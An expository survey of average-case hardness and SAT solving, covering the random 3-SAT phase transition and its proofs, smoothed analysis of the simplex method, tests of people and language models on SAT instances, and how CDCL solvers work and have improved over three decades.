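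Hirahara (2019), in *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP*, avoided part of this barrier by using the fact that the average-case solver is fast, which a black-box reduction cannot do. He studied the task of finding the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit, and proved that if NP is easy on average, a fast randomised algorithm can solve it approximately for *every* string. If the shortest program has k bits, the algorithm finds one only about √k bits longer, though that program may run for somewhat longer than the limit. The program contains the solver's code, so it runs quickly only if the solver does. Heuristica would be impossible if this approximation task were NP-hard, but Hirahara did not prove that it is.

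His 2021 paper starts from a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If some NP problem whose instances each have at most one witness cannot be solved in 2^O(n/log n) steps on n-bit inputs, then some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution. If we assume only that some NP problem, with any number of witnesses per instance, is this hard, the result rules out only average-case algorithms whose running time on each input can be predicted quickly.

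Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not undermine these theorems. SAT was never a candidate for the hard problem, because writing down m clauses takes about m log m bits, so trying every setting of the variables in an n-bit formula takes only 2^O(n/log n) steps. Hirahara instead considered problems such as finding the smallest circuit for a function, given a full table of its values.

Engineers would learn little even from a proof that P ≠ NP makes some samplable distribution hard. That distribution might well be artificial, and the formulas that come from chip design could be as easy to solve as they are now.

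### Short descriptions do not make instances easy

A theorem from 1992 shows that an instance with a short description isn't necessarily easier to solve than a random one. One popular explanation for the success of solvers assumes that it is. On this explanation, real instances are easier because they come from simple processes and so have short descriptions.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The *universal distribution* gives each string x the weight 2^(−K(x)), so a string of a million zeros gets far more weight than a typical record of a million coin tosses. Li and Vitanyi (1992) proved in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that for any algorithm that always halts, the average running time under this distribution equals the worst-case running time up to a constant factor.

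The proof considers the first n-bit input, in alphabetical order, on which an algorithm A is slowest. However intricate this input looks, it has a short description, because a program can find it by running A on every n-bit input. The universal distribution therefore gives it at least a fixed share, 1/c, of the total weight at that length. So A's average running time under this distribution is at least 1/c of its worst-case running time.

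Quicksort, a popular sorting method, shows that this can happen with ordinary inputs. Its basic version takes about n log n steps on a randomly ordered list but about n² on one that is already sorted. Sorted lists are simple, so the universal distribution gives them enough weight to raise the average to about n² as well. They are also common in practice, and Li and Vitanyi observe that programmers often choose a different method or a randomised version for this reason. The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on average under the universal distribution.

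Li and Vitanyi drew a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports, that worst-case complexity should matter in practice. They reasoned that real inputs probably come from computable distributions, and that the universal distribution approximates all of those. But tossing coins also gives a computable distribution, and Quicksort is fast under it. The constant c can also be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the length of the program that picks out the slow inputs, and that program has to include A. For a SAT solver with a megabyte of code, c could be around 2^8,000,000. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about formulas with fewer than about eight million variables, since trying every setting of the variables takes fewer than c steps.

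Finding the slow input also requires running A on all 2ⁿ inputs, which factories and design offices don't do. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) studied a version of the universal distribution that counts only programs that finish within a time limit. They showed that, under a hardness assumption, this version plays the same universal role among samplable distributions.

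The theorem removes one reason for expecting real instances to be easy, though it doesn't show that they are hard. An instance is easy because it has some regularity that an algorithm can use, such as a small backdoor (a set of variables that, once set correctly, leaves an easy problem). A short description doesn't guarantee that an instance has such a regularity.

### Adding noise to the worst case

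Linear programming is MILP without the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. It is in P, so it isn't an example of coping with NP-hardness, but it offers the best-studied gap between very poor worst-case performance and excellent performance in practice. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, and some corner of the region is optimal if an optimum exists. The simplex method, in use since 1948, moves from corner to corner, improving the objective as it goes. A *pivot rule* determines which corner comes next.

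In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a region where some pivot rules make the simplex method take a long route to the best corner. In two dimensions, the task is to make y as large as possible when x lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4. From the corner (0, 0), one step leads to the best corner, (0, 1). But a rule that changes x whenever doing so increases y takes three steps, to (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and then (0, 1), and so visits all four corners. The n-dimensional version is a squashed cube with 2ⁿ corners, and the simplex method can take 2ⁿ − 1 steps to visit them all. But in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025).

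Random linear programs don't explain well why the simplex method is fast in practice, because they lack the structure of real ones. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. An adversary chooses the worst linear program it can, and then every number in it receives a little random noise with standard deviation σ. They proved that a version of the simplex method takes an expected number of steps polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. Instances that make the method slow, such as the Klee–Minty cube, therefore seem to depend on precise values that small random changes disrupt.

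The first bound was polynomial but enormous, on the order of σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n constraints. For 10 variables, 20 constraints and σ = 0.01, this comes to about 10²²⁷ steps, though the feasible region has at most 184,756 corners. Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound to the order of σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4), which gives some 40,000 steps in the same example if we ignore the hidden constant. Judging from experience, the actual number would be a few dozen. Much of the improvement came from having the algorithm choose a random direction, whereas earlier proofs relied entirely on the noise in the data. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no pivot rule can reduce the dependence on σ further, apart from logarithmic factors.

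*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) argues that smoothed analysis doesn't explain why the simplex method works, because the noise it adds doesn't resemble anything in real linear programs. Fewer than 0.1% of the entries in a typical real program are non-zero, and the noise makes all of them non-zero. The theorem fails if noise is added only to the non-zero entries, because the simplex method with a standard pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps on a Klee–Minty cube with this kind of noise.

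The theory also predicts better performance with more noise, but the manuals for real solvers advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. The numbers in real programs are also often related in ways that independent noise destroys. For example, one constraint in the test problem PILOT4 contains coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819. When each coefficient changes at random by as little as 0.1%, the original solution misses the constraint by an average of 150% of the required amount.

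Bach and colleagues looked for the explanation in the software by reading the source code of two solvers and the manuals of two others, and by talking to developers. They found that every major solver adds small random amounts to the limits in the constraints before or during its search, and accepts solutions that violate a constraint by about one part in a million. They proved that a simplex method with these features takes polynomially many steps on average, provided the user has scaled the problem sensibly. They also measured the relevant width of the feasible region on a standard benchmark set, and it was small for most instances. The proof does not perturb the user's matrix, so it applies to programs whose matrices are mostly zeros. It still assumes exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that they chose partly because they could analyse it.

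Theorists have also applied smoothed analysis to heuristics for NP-hard problems, including one that improves a travelling salesman's tour by replacing two links at a time. Smoothed analysis is less natural for SAT because a formula contains no measurements to perturb. If a formula describes a chip, randomly changing a clause makes it describe a different chip, which probably wouldn't work.

### Instances with a clear best answer

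Yonatan Bilu and Nati Linial suggested another restriction, to stable instances, whose best solution remains the best even after an adversary multiplies each distance or weight by any factor between 1 and some limit, such as 2. The idea suits clustering, which sorts data points into groups of similar ones and is NP-hard in several standard forms. If tiny changes in the measurements would regroup a hospital's patients, the groups probably reflect measurement error more than real types of patient, and finding the exact optimum isn't worth the trouble. Amit Daniely, Linial and Michael Saks made this argument in their 2012 paper, *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*.

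Several theorems support part of this by showing that fast algorithms find nearly optimal clusters when the data meet some stability condition. One such condition requires every point to be closer to the centre of its own cluster than to any other centre by some factor. If the factor is 3 and two centres lie 10 km apart on a straight road, any point between them must be within 2.5 km of one of the centres, so the middle half of the stretch between them must be empty.

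Shai Ben-David replied to the slogan in *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015), objecting that the theorems need clusters to be much further apart than they are in real data. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) reviews his analysis and agrees that the conditions are "rather extreme". It also cites earlier work by Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman, who compared several definitions of well-clustered data. For each definition, data that met it were easy to cluster, but deciding whether a data set met it was NP-hard. An analyst therefore can't generally check in advance whether the guarantee applies.

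Stability is also less relevant to planning and routing. A delivery company wants a short route, even if a slight change in traffic would make a different route the best. An instance with thousands of almost equally short routes is unstable, but a good route may be easy to find.

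## Experiments on random instances: where the hard cases lie

Researchers can generate random instances from a distribution they specify, which they can't do for an industry's inputs. Since the early 1990s they have tested solvers on random 3-SAT formulas because they can change one property of the input at a time and measure the effect on the search.

To draw a formula with n variables and m clauses, a program builds each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. The experimenter varies the *clause ratio*, m/n. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the ratio is 4 and the average variable appears in 12 clauses.

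### The peak near the threshold

In 1991 Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* that, for several NP-complete problems, the hard random instances lie close to a critical value of some quantity like the clause ratio. A year later David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque studied SAT in detail. Earlier experimenters had often found random formulas surprisingly easy, and the new study showed that this result depended on how those experimenters had generated the formulas.

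The critical ratio of clauses to variables for random 3-SAT is about 4.27. Almost every formula is satisfiable well below this ratio, and almost none is well above it. The change happens over a narrower range of ratios as the number of variables grows. Researchers call this change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water.

A backtracking solver guesses values one at a time and undoes a guess when it leads to a contradiction. It needs few guesses at low ratios, the most near the threshold, and fewer again at high ratios. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) reproduced this pattern in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, using the solver MiniSat on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of guesses peaked near a ratio of 4.26.

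When a solver sets x to true, every clause that contains "not x" loses one entry that could have made it true. Once a clause has only one entry left, the solver has to make that entry true, which may shorten other clauses. At a ratio of 2, a guess shortens about three clauses, and there are so many solutions that a guess rarely rules them all out. At a ratio of 20, a guess shortens about 30 clauses, and a wrong one soon produces a contradiction. Near the threshold, solutions are very rare or absent, and the solver may have to set many more variables before it discovers that an early guess was wrong.

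### What mathematicians have proved about the threshold

Simple counting shows that the threshold cannot be higher than about 5.19. As in MAX-3SAT, each clause holds with probability 7/8, so a fixed assignment satisfies all m random clauses with probability (7/8)^m. Since there are 2ⁿ assignments, the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m.

The probability that a formula has at least one solution is at most this expected number. When m/n exceeds 1/log₂(8/7), about 5.19, the expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost every formula is unsatisfiable.

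This bound is too high because a few formulas with a huge number of solutions can dominate the average. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, yet almost none of the formulas has any.

Mathematicians lowered the bound by counting fewer solutions. Every satisfiable formula has a solution in which no variable can change from false to true without breaking a clause, so it is enough to count only those solutions. This and later refinements brought the bound to 4.4898.

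In *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, Vorobyev (2026) instead compares the formula with a simpler system in which coin tosses replace two of the three entries in each clause, so that every constraint concerns a single variable. Some variables then have contradictory constraints. By counting these variables, Vorobyev shows that, at a ratio of 4.268, every assignment breaks a number of clauses that grows in proportion to n. The proof has passed a computer check in Lean. For the lower bound, researchers have shown that certain algorithms almost always find a solution at ratios up to 3.52.

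These bounds do not prove that there is a fixed threshold. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the transition becomes sharp as n grows, but his result left open whether its location keeps shifting with n. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) rules out such shifting when every clause has k entries and k is above some unspecified constant. It also proves that the threshold is where statistical physicists had predicted. The physicists' non-rigorous method groups the solutions into clusters, estimates the number of clusters, and places the threshold where that number falls to zero. For large k the threshold is very close to 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2. At k = 10 this formula gives about 708.9, while simple counting gives an upper bound of 709.4, so counting is far more accurate for long clauses than for short ones.

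The question stayed open for 3-SAT until 2026. That August, Carenini (2026) proved in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* that the transition occurs within a range of at most about n/log n clauses, improving on the previous bound of n/log log n. Carenini then narrowed the range much further and so proved that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length of three or more. An internal OpenAI model produced another proof shortly afterwards, which Gamarnik (2026) rewrote for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

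OpenAI's proof adds random clauses to a formula one at a time and records when it becomes unsatisfiable. A variable is *frozen* if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable only if all the clause's variables are frozen at the wrong values. If a tenth of the variables are frozen, a random three-variable clause meets this condition with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The proof first shows that few variables are frozen on average over the whole process. It then follows that the number of clauses needed to make a random formula unsatisfiable varies little from one formula to another. For 3-SAT with n variables, it varies by at most about n^(5/6) clauses, which becomes a negligible fraction of n as n grows.

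The proof then compares a formula on n variables with two separate formulas that divide the same variables and clauses between them. The frozen variables may be split unevenly between the two parts, which can only increase the average chance that a new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable. The split version is therefore less likely to be satisfiable, so the breaking ratio for n variables cannot be much lower than the smaller of the ratios for the two parts. Going from n to n + 1 variables cannot lower the ratio by much either. Both margins shrink fast enough as n grows that the ratio, which is bounded, must approach a limit.

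The theorem doesn't give the location of the 3-SAT threshold. Physicists predict 4.267, but the proved bounds are 3.52 and 4.268. A problem can also have a sharp threshold and still be easy. Random 2-SAT has one at a ratio of exactly 1, and linear-time algorithms solve every 2-SAT formula.

### Hard formulas on either side of the peak

Above the threshold, formulas are easier only relative to those at the peak. Backtracking solvers in effect produce *resolution proofs*, which repeatedly combine two clauses containing opposite forms of a variable until they reach a contradiction. For example, "x or y" and "not x, or z" together give "y or z". In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, almost every random 3-SAT formula has only exponentially long resolution proofs. A higher ratio lowers the base of the exponential, so measurements at a single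 formula size show an easy region. The same lower bound applies to solvers that use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the method behind most modern SAT solvers.

An algorithm that does not work by resolution could escape this limit. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not work by resolution. But Dias and Lima calculate that, for random 3-SAT at the threshold, the running time OpenAI proved drops below 2ⁿ only when the number of variables has more than 500 billion binary digits.

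Below the threshold, difficulty depends heavily on the algorithm. Mausam's lecture slides, *Advanced Satisfiability*, give approximate limits for several methods as of 2005.

| Method | Highest clause ratio at which it works | Variables it can handle near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking (Davis–Putnam) | 3.6 | 400 |
| GSAT | 3.92 | 1,000 |
| WalkSAT | 4.1 | 100,000 |
| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 1,000,000 |

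GSAT and WalkSAT are local search methods that start from a random assignment and change one variable at a time. GSAT makes the change that leaves the fewest unsatisfied clauses, while WalkSAT picks an unsatisfied clause and changes one of its variables, sometimes chosen at random.

Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation in 2002 by turning the physicists' calculation about clusters into an algorithm. For each variable in each clause, the algorithm estimates the fraction of clusters in which the other variables all fail to satisfy the clause, so that this variable must satisfy it. It recalculates these estimates from one another until they converge. Then it sets the variables with the strongest bias towards true or false, simplifies the formula and repeats.

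A formula with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2 is less than 2% below the threshold. By Mausam's figures, it was too hard for WalkSAT but not for survey propagation, which uses a regularity in how solutions cluster that earlier methods had not used. This large gain came from structure that people had missed rather than from faster hardware, and the instances had no design or purpose behind them. The slides record little comparable progress on unsatisfiable formulas.

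Another experiment shows that an NP-complete problem can be easy on random instances even at the threshold. In 1999 Rémi Monasson and colleagues studied *2+p-SAT*, in which a fraction p of the clauses have three entries and the rest have two. The problem is NP-complete for every p above zero, but the median computation needed to solve a formula grew linearly with the number of variables for p up to 0.4, and exponentially for larger p.

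The two-entry clauses explain the easy cases. They contradict each other once there is more than one of them per variable, whatever the three-entry clauses require. With p = 0.4, this happens at an overall ratio of clauses to variables of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. For p up to 0.4, there are too few three-entry clauses to cause a contradiction at a lower ratio. Because the experimenters chose p, they could attribute the change from linear to exponential growth to the mix of clauses.

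### The overlap gap

With long clauses, solutions exist at ratios far above those where known algorithms can find them quickly. Suppose each clause has 100 entries, and measure the clause ratio in units of 2¹⁰⁰. If we keep only the leading terms of the formulas, solutions exist up to 0.69. The best polynomial-time algorithm cited in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (Bresler and Huang, 2021) is Amin Coja-Oghlan's Fix, which finds them only up to about 0.046.

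Around the ratio where Fix stops working, the solutions break up into exponentially many clusters that are far apart. Changing one variable in a typical solution then usually requires changing a fixed fraction of all the others, so a search that makes small changes is likely to get stuck.

David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan found a way to turn this picture into proofs that algorithms fail. They used the *overlap gap property*, which in its simplest form means that two solutions may be close together or far apart but never at a medium distance. The argument applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when one clause changes, and it goes like this:

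1. Run the algorithm on a random formula, then replace the clauses with new random ones, one at a time, until none of the originals is left. Run the algorithm again after each replacement.
2. The first and last outputs belong to unrelated formulas, so they differ in about half the variables.
3. Each replacement changes the output only slightly, so some output along the way is at a medium distance from the first.
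4. If the gap also holds between solutions of different formulas in this sequence, these two outputs cannot both be solutions, so the algorithm has failed on at least one formula.

Bresler and Huang strengthened the argument by considering many solutions at once. They ruled out algorithms that calculate each variable's value with a low-degree polynomial in the data describing the formula. This class includes Fix, as well as survey propagation if the number of update rounds grows slowly or not at all. In the example with 100 entries per clause, these algorithms fail above a ratio of about 0.23, roughly five times the limit for Fix. Bresler and Huang believe the true limit for all efficient algorithms is the same as the limit for Fix.

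These results hold for large k and do not extend to 3-SAT. Judging by the leading terms, the bound is below the satisfiability threshold only when clauses have at least 22 literals. In 3-SAT, survey propagation succeeds nearly up to the threshold.

The results do not rule out an efficient algorithm of another kind, and random XOR-SAT has one. Each constraint in XOR-SAT specifies whether an odd or even number of its variables are true. As in random k-SAT, the solutions form clusters that are far apart, which makes stable algorithms fail. But the constraints are linear equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so a computer can solve them in polynomial time by eliminating variables one by one. Someone who had only tried local search might conclude that these instances were intractable. Nobody knows of a similar method for random k-SAT, or has proved that there is none.

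### How people do on graded instances

Psychologists and economists have given people small instances of several NP-hard problems. In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw short tours through 10 or 20 points, and most of the tours were close to the best known. Difficulty depended on the number of points inside the outer boundary, not the total number. The shortest tour always visits the boundary points in order, so people only have to decide where to fit in the inner points. Exact algorithms are also fast when there are few inner points, so in this case the same instances are easy for both people and computers.

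Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts studied how people solve the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They measured each instance's difficulty by how many items a person must choose correctly before a simple rule, taking the item with the most value per unit of weight, completes the best selection. In their 2016 paper, *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, performance fell as this number rose, and only a minority of participants found the best selection.

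In 2022 Juan Pablo Franco, Murawski, Bossaerts and colleagues extended this work to the knapsack, travelling salesman and 3-SAT problems. Measures of hardness taken from computer science, including closeness to the phase transition, predicted how long people took and how often they were right. This suggests that the same instances tend to be hard for both people and algorithms. But the instances were all small enough for a computer to solve almost instantly, so the experiments do not show how human effort grows with size.

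### Language models across the threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on a pool of about 5,000 random formulas with at most 10 variables. They presented the formulas either as lists of clauses or as puzzles about choosing dishes for people with different tastes. When asked for a solution, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did better near the threshold than the other four on easy formulas. Its written reasoning included backtracking and other steps that SAT solvers use, but also mistakes such as overlooking one clause out of 48.

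The drop in accuracy could have occurred without the weaker models searching as a solver does. A model that doesn't search can still do well at low ratios, because many assignments work, and at high ratios, by treating a long list of clauses as a sign that there is no solution. Hazra and colleagues found that the weaker models were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, both near the threshold and away from it, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. All of these formulas were also tiny, since 10 variables have only 1,024 possible settings.

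Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. In one experiment, they drew 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, and asked the models to report how many guesses they had made. The reported counts did not peak near the threshold. This is weak evidence about effort, because a model's reported count may not match the number of guesses it made.

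More seriously, the models tended to call every formula satisfiable. That answer is almost always right at a ratio of 3.5 and almost always wrong at 5.5, so accuracy depends on the mix of formulas in the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly. GPT-5 did well on small formulas, but the models had very limited ability above 25 variables. On similar pairs of 2-SAT formulas, several reasoning models still scored very high with more than 50 variables. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests seven public models and reduces the same bias by also requiring a satisfying assignment.

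Stronger models can solve harder instances. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models failed SAT tasks from the third level of difficulty onwards, while GPT-5 Pro solved all of them up to the sixth. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro date from 2025, so these results probably understate what current models can do. The tests also measured unaided reasoning, whereas a model that can run programs could pass the formula to MiniSat, which Zhang and colleagues used to find the correct answers.

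These trials cannot separate the effect of the clause ratio from that of difficulty for solvers, because in random formulas the two change together. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) kept the ratio at about 2.67 and varied the difficulty. Each formula describes a network and specifies whether the number of active links at each point must be odd or even. These numbers would have to add up to an odd total, which is impossible because each active link is counted twice, once at each end. Solvers can refute such a formula easily if the network is shaped like a ladder, but not if it is tangled, with three links at every point. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose encountered a median of 117 contradictions on ladders and 5,550 on tangled networks.

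Three language models each judged 60 formulas of each type:

| Model | Correct on ladders (easy for solvers) | Correct on tangled networks (hard for solvers) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 30% |

Across all three models, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher on ladders, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). The clause ratio didn't predict accuracy either. Random unsatisfiable formulas at a ratio of about 6 were even easier than ladders for Glucose, but the models were right on 27%, 0% and 2% of them.

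None of these were frontier models, and their low scores partly reflect a tendency to answer "satisfiable". The way a formula is written can also matter a great deal. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in a set of unsatisfiable formulas, which does not change the length of their shortest resolution proofs. Llama 3.3 classified all the originals correctly but only 7% of the altered versions.

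An instance that is hard for one solver may be easy for another that works differently. Formulas near the threshold were hard for backtracking programs, local search, people and most of the language models, but the models also struggled for other reasons.

### From random formulas to industrial ones

Experimenters can establish causes by controlling how they generate formulas. If they draw many formulas with the same number of variables and raise only the clause ratio, the average change in search effort must come from the ratio. But this conclusion applies only to formulas drawn the same way, and industrial formulas are not random. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) write in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that the difficulty of industrial formulas correlates little with measures based on the clause ratio.

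One reason is that an average can hide the part of an instance that determines its difficulty. Mausam describes the 1994 exam timetable at Edinburgh University as a network of 59 points, one for each exam, and 594 links, each joining two exams that cannot take place at the same time. Ten of the exams all clashed with one another. The chance of such a group in a random network with the same numbers of points and links is about one in ten billion. Yet the group accounted for almost all the effort needed to solve the problem.

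Structure can also make a huge instance easy. Mausam shows extracts from a formula used to check a hardware or software design. The formula would fill about 15,000 printed pages. Its first clauses have two entries each, and one clause thousands of pages later has 59. A single ratio of clauses to variables is a poor description of such a mixture. The solver Chaff handled the formula in less than a minute, while random formulas near the threshold reached the limit of the Davis–Putnam method at about 400 variables.

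## How SAT solvers work and what their record shows

Chaff, the solver that solved the 15,000-page design formula in less than a minute, uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Unlike older backtracking programs, a CDCL solver works out why its guesses led to a contradiction and adds the reason to the formula as a new clause, which keeps it from failing the same way again.

### One conflict, step by step

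Suppose that p, q, r, s, t, u, v and w are software packages, and that each variable is true if a computer has that package. Six clauses describe which combinations work:

1. not p, or q (p needs q)
2. not r, or s (r needs s)
3. not t, or u (t needs u)
4. not u, or v (u needs v)
5. not q, or not u, or w (q and u together need w)
6. not v, or not w (v and w clash)

The formula is easy because a computer with no packages satisfies all six clauses, but a solver that tries "true" first has trouble. After each guess, the solver *propagates*, which means it looks for clauses in which only one entry can still be true and makes that entry true.

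| Level | Guess | Values that propagation forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p is true | q is true (clause 1) |
| 2 | r is true | s is true (clause 2) |
| 3 | t is true | u is true (clause 3), v is true (clause 4), w is true (clause 5) |

Clause 6 now fails, because v and w are both true. An older solver would reverse its latest guess and set t to false, but a CDCL solver first traces the cause of the conflict. Clause 5 forced w to be true because q and u were true, and clause 4 forced v to be true because u was true. So q and u are enough to produce the conflict, and the solver adds the clause "not q, or not u". The new clause rules out any computer with both q and u, which none of the six original clauses does on its own.

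Each step of this tracing is a resolution step. Combining clauses 6 and 5 gives "not v, or not q, or not u", and combining that with clause 4 gives the learned clause. The solver stops at u instead of going one step further back to t because u is by then the only value from level 3 still involved. A clause about u also helps when a package other than t needs u.

The solver then jumps back to level 1, the earliest level at which the learned clause forces a value. This undoes the guess about r, which had nothing to do with the conflict. Since q is still true, the learned clause makes u false and clause 3 makes t false. The solver can now set r, s and v to true and w to false, which satisfies all the clauses.

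This saves little work here but can save a huge amount in a large formula. If thirty unrelated guesses came between p and t, a backtracking solver might reach the clash between q and u again under each of the roughly one billion combinations of those guesses, while a CDCL solver would need to reach it only once.

If a conflict occurs when no guesses are in force, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the learned clauses form a resolution proof. Because a solver can use a learned clause many times, these proofs can be exponentially shorter than those from backtracking alone, as Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*. A much simpler program can check the proofs, which helps protect users from bugs in the solver.

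### What the other components contribute

In the 1990s, the solver GRASP introduced this combination of learning and jumping back, and Chaff made it fast in 2001. Much of Chaff's speed came from doing less work during propagation. Chaff watches two entries in each clause and examines the clause again only when one of them becomes false. Until then, it can ignore changes to the other 57 entries in a 59-entry clause.

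*Variable scoring* decides which variable to guess next. The solver picks the variable with the highest score, which rises when the variable takes part in a conflict and fades as the search goes on. After the conflict in the example, q and u would rank above r and s. This keeps the search in the part of the formula that has recently been causing conflicts. Machine learning has so far improved little on such scores. *SAT-ACT* (2026) used it to guide the choice of variables in CaDiCaL, a leading solver, and solved 773 of 1,200 competition formulas, compared with 768 for CaDiCaL alone.

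*Restarts* limit the time lost to a bad early guess. The solver periodically drops all its guesses and begins again, but keeps the learned clauses. Many solvers also remember the last value of each variable, so they can quickly rebuild the useful part of their previous assignment. Since 2016 several winning solvers have alternated between a search mode suited to satisfiable formulas and one suited to unsatisfiable formulas.

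*Clause deletion* regularly removes learned clauses that are likely to be useless, because every extra clause takes up memory and slows propagation. The solver Glucose predicted which clauses would be useful by counting how many guess levels each clause's variables came from, and it kept those with low counts. The learned clause in the example has a count of two.

*Simplification* rewrites the formula before or during the search. In one method, the solver removes a variable x by combining every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x". Suppose x appears in these five clauses:

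- not x, or a
- not x, or b
- not x, or c
- x, or not a, or not b
- x, or d

Two of the six combinations are always true, such as "a, or not a, or not b". The other four are "c, or not a, or not b", "a or d", "b or d" and "c or d". They replace the original five clauses, so the formula loses a variable and a clause. The solver eliminates a variable only when doing so doesn't increase the number of clauses. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, call this the most important and effective preprocessing available.

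Adding a variable can also help. Suppose a formula has 400 clauses that pair each of the variables a₁ to a₂₀ with each of the variables d₁ to d₂₀, as in "a₁ or d₁" and "a₁ or d₂". Together, these clauses require all the a's or all the d's to be true. A new variable x can express the same requirement in 40 clauses, with "not x, or a₁" and so on for the a's, and "x, or d₁" and so on for the d's. All the a's must then be true if x is true, and all the d's must be true if x is false.

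*Symmetry breaking* removes another kind of repeated work. If a factory has ten identical machines, every schedule has 3,628,800 copies that differ only in the machines' names, and a solver may have to reject each copy of a bad schedule separately. Extra clauses can rule out most of the copies in advance. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) alternates this step with simplification, since simplifying a formula can reveal further symmetries. The method improved CaDiCaL's score by 22% on the formulas of the 2025 SAT Competition. The score is based on running time, and each unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit.

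These descriptions explain what each component is for, but not how much it contributes to a modern solver's speed. The components affect one another, and Fichte and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to analyse these interactions more carefully.

### How large the solved formulas are

CDCL solvers had an early success in *bounded model checking*, a method of hardware verification. An engineer writes a formula that describes the first k steps of a circuit's operation and is satisfiable only if an error can occur within those steps. The benchmarks from around 2000 had tens of thousands of variables and clauses. According to Fichte and colleagues, CDCL solvers solved them up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. By 2014 hardware and software designers were routinely solving formulas with millions of variables. In planning, Rintanen's satellite formula had nearly 20 million.

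The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, however. One of the best-known mathematical results from SAT solving is that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some Pythagorean triple will be all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The formula needs at most one variable per number, yet the proof of unsatisfiability took up about 200 terabytes. Rintanen's formula had more than 2,500 times as many variables but took only seconds to solve.

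Formulas can be hard at even smaller sizes. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) reports a test of five solver set-ups on formulas with at most 200 variables. On one formula with 160 variables, none of the five finished within a minute. On another with 132 variables, MiniSat again ran out of time, and Kissat, a much newer solver, took 36 seconds, but a different set-up needed only 0.009 seconds.

### Three decades of solvers on the same machines

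Biere and colleagues collected winning solvers from competitions since 1992 and other historically important solvers, and repaired the old code to run on modern computers. They ran all the solvers on identical machines with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, so any difference in the results comes from the software.

| Solver | Solved from the 2022 set (400 formulas) | Solved from the 2023 set (400) | Solved from the anniversary set (5,355) |
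|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1997 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

The anniversary set brings together formulas from earlier competitions. The share of these formulas that the listed solvers left unsolved fell from 68% in 2001 to 26% in 2021. The hardware was the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from better methods and better implementations.

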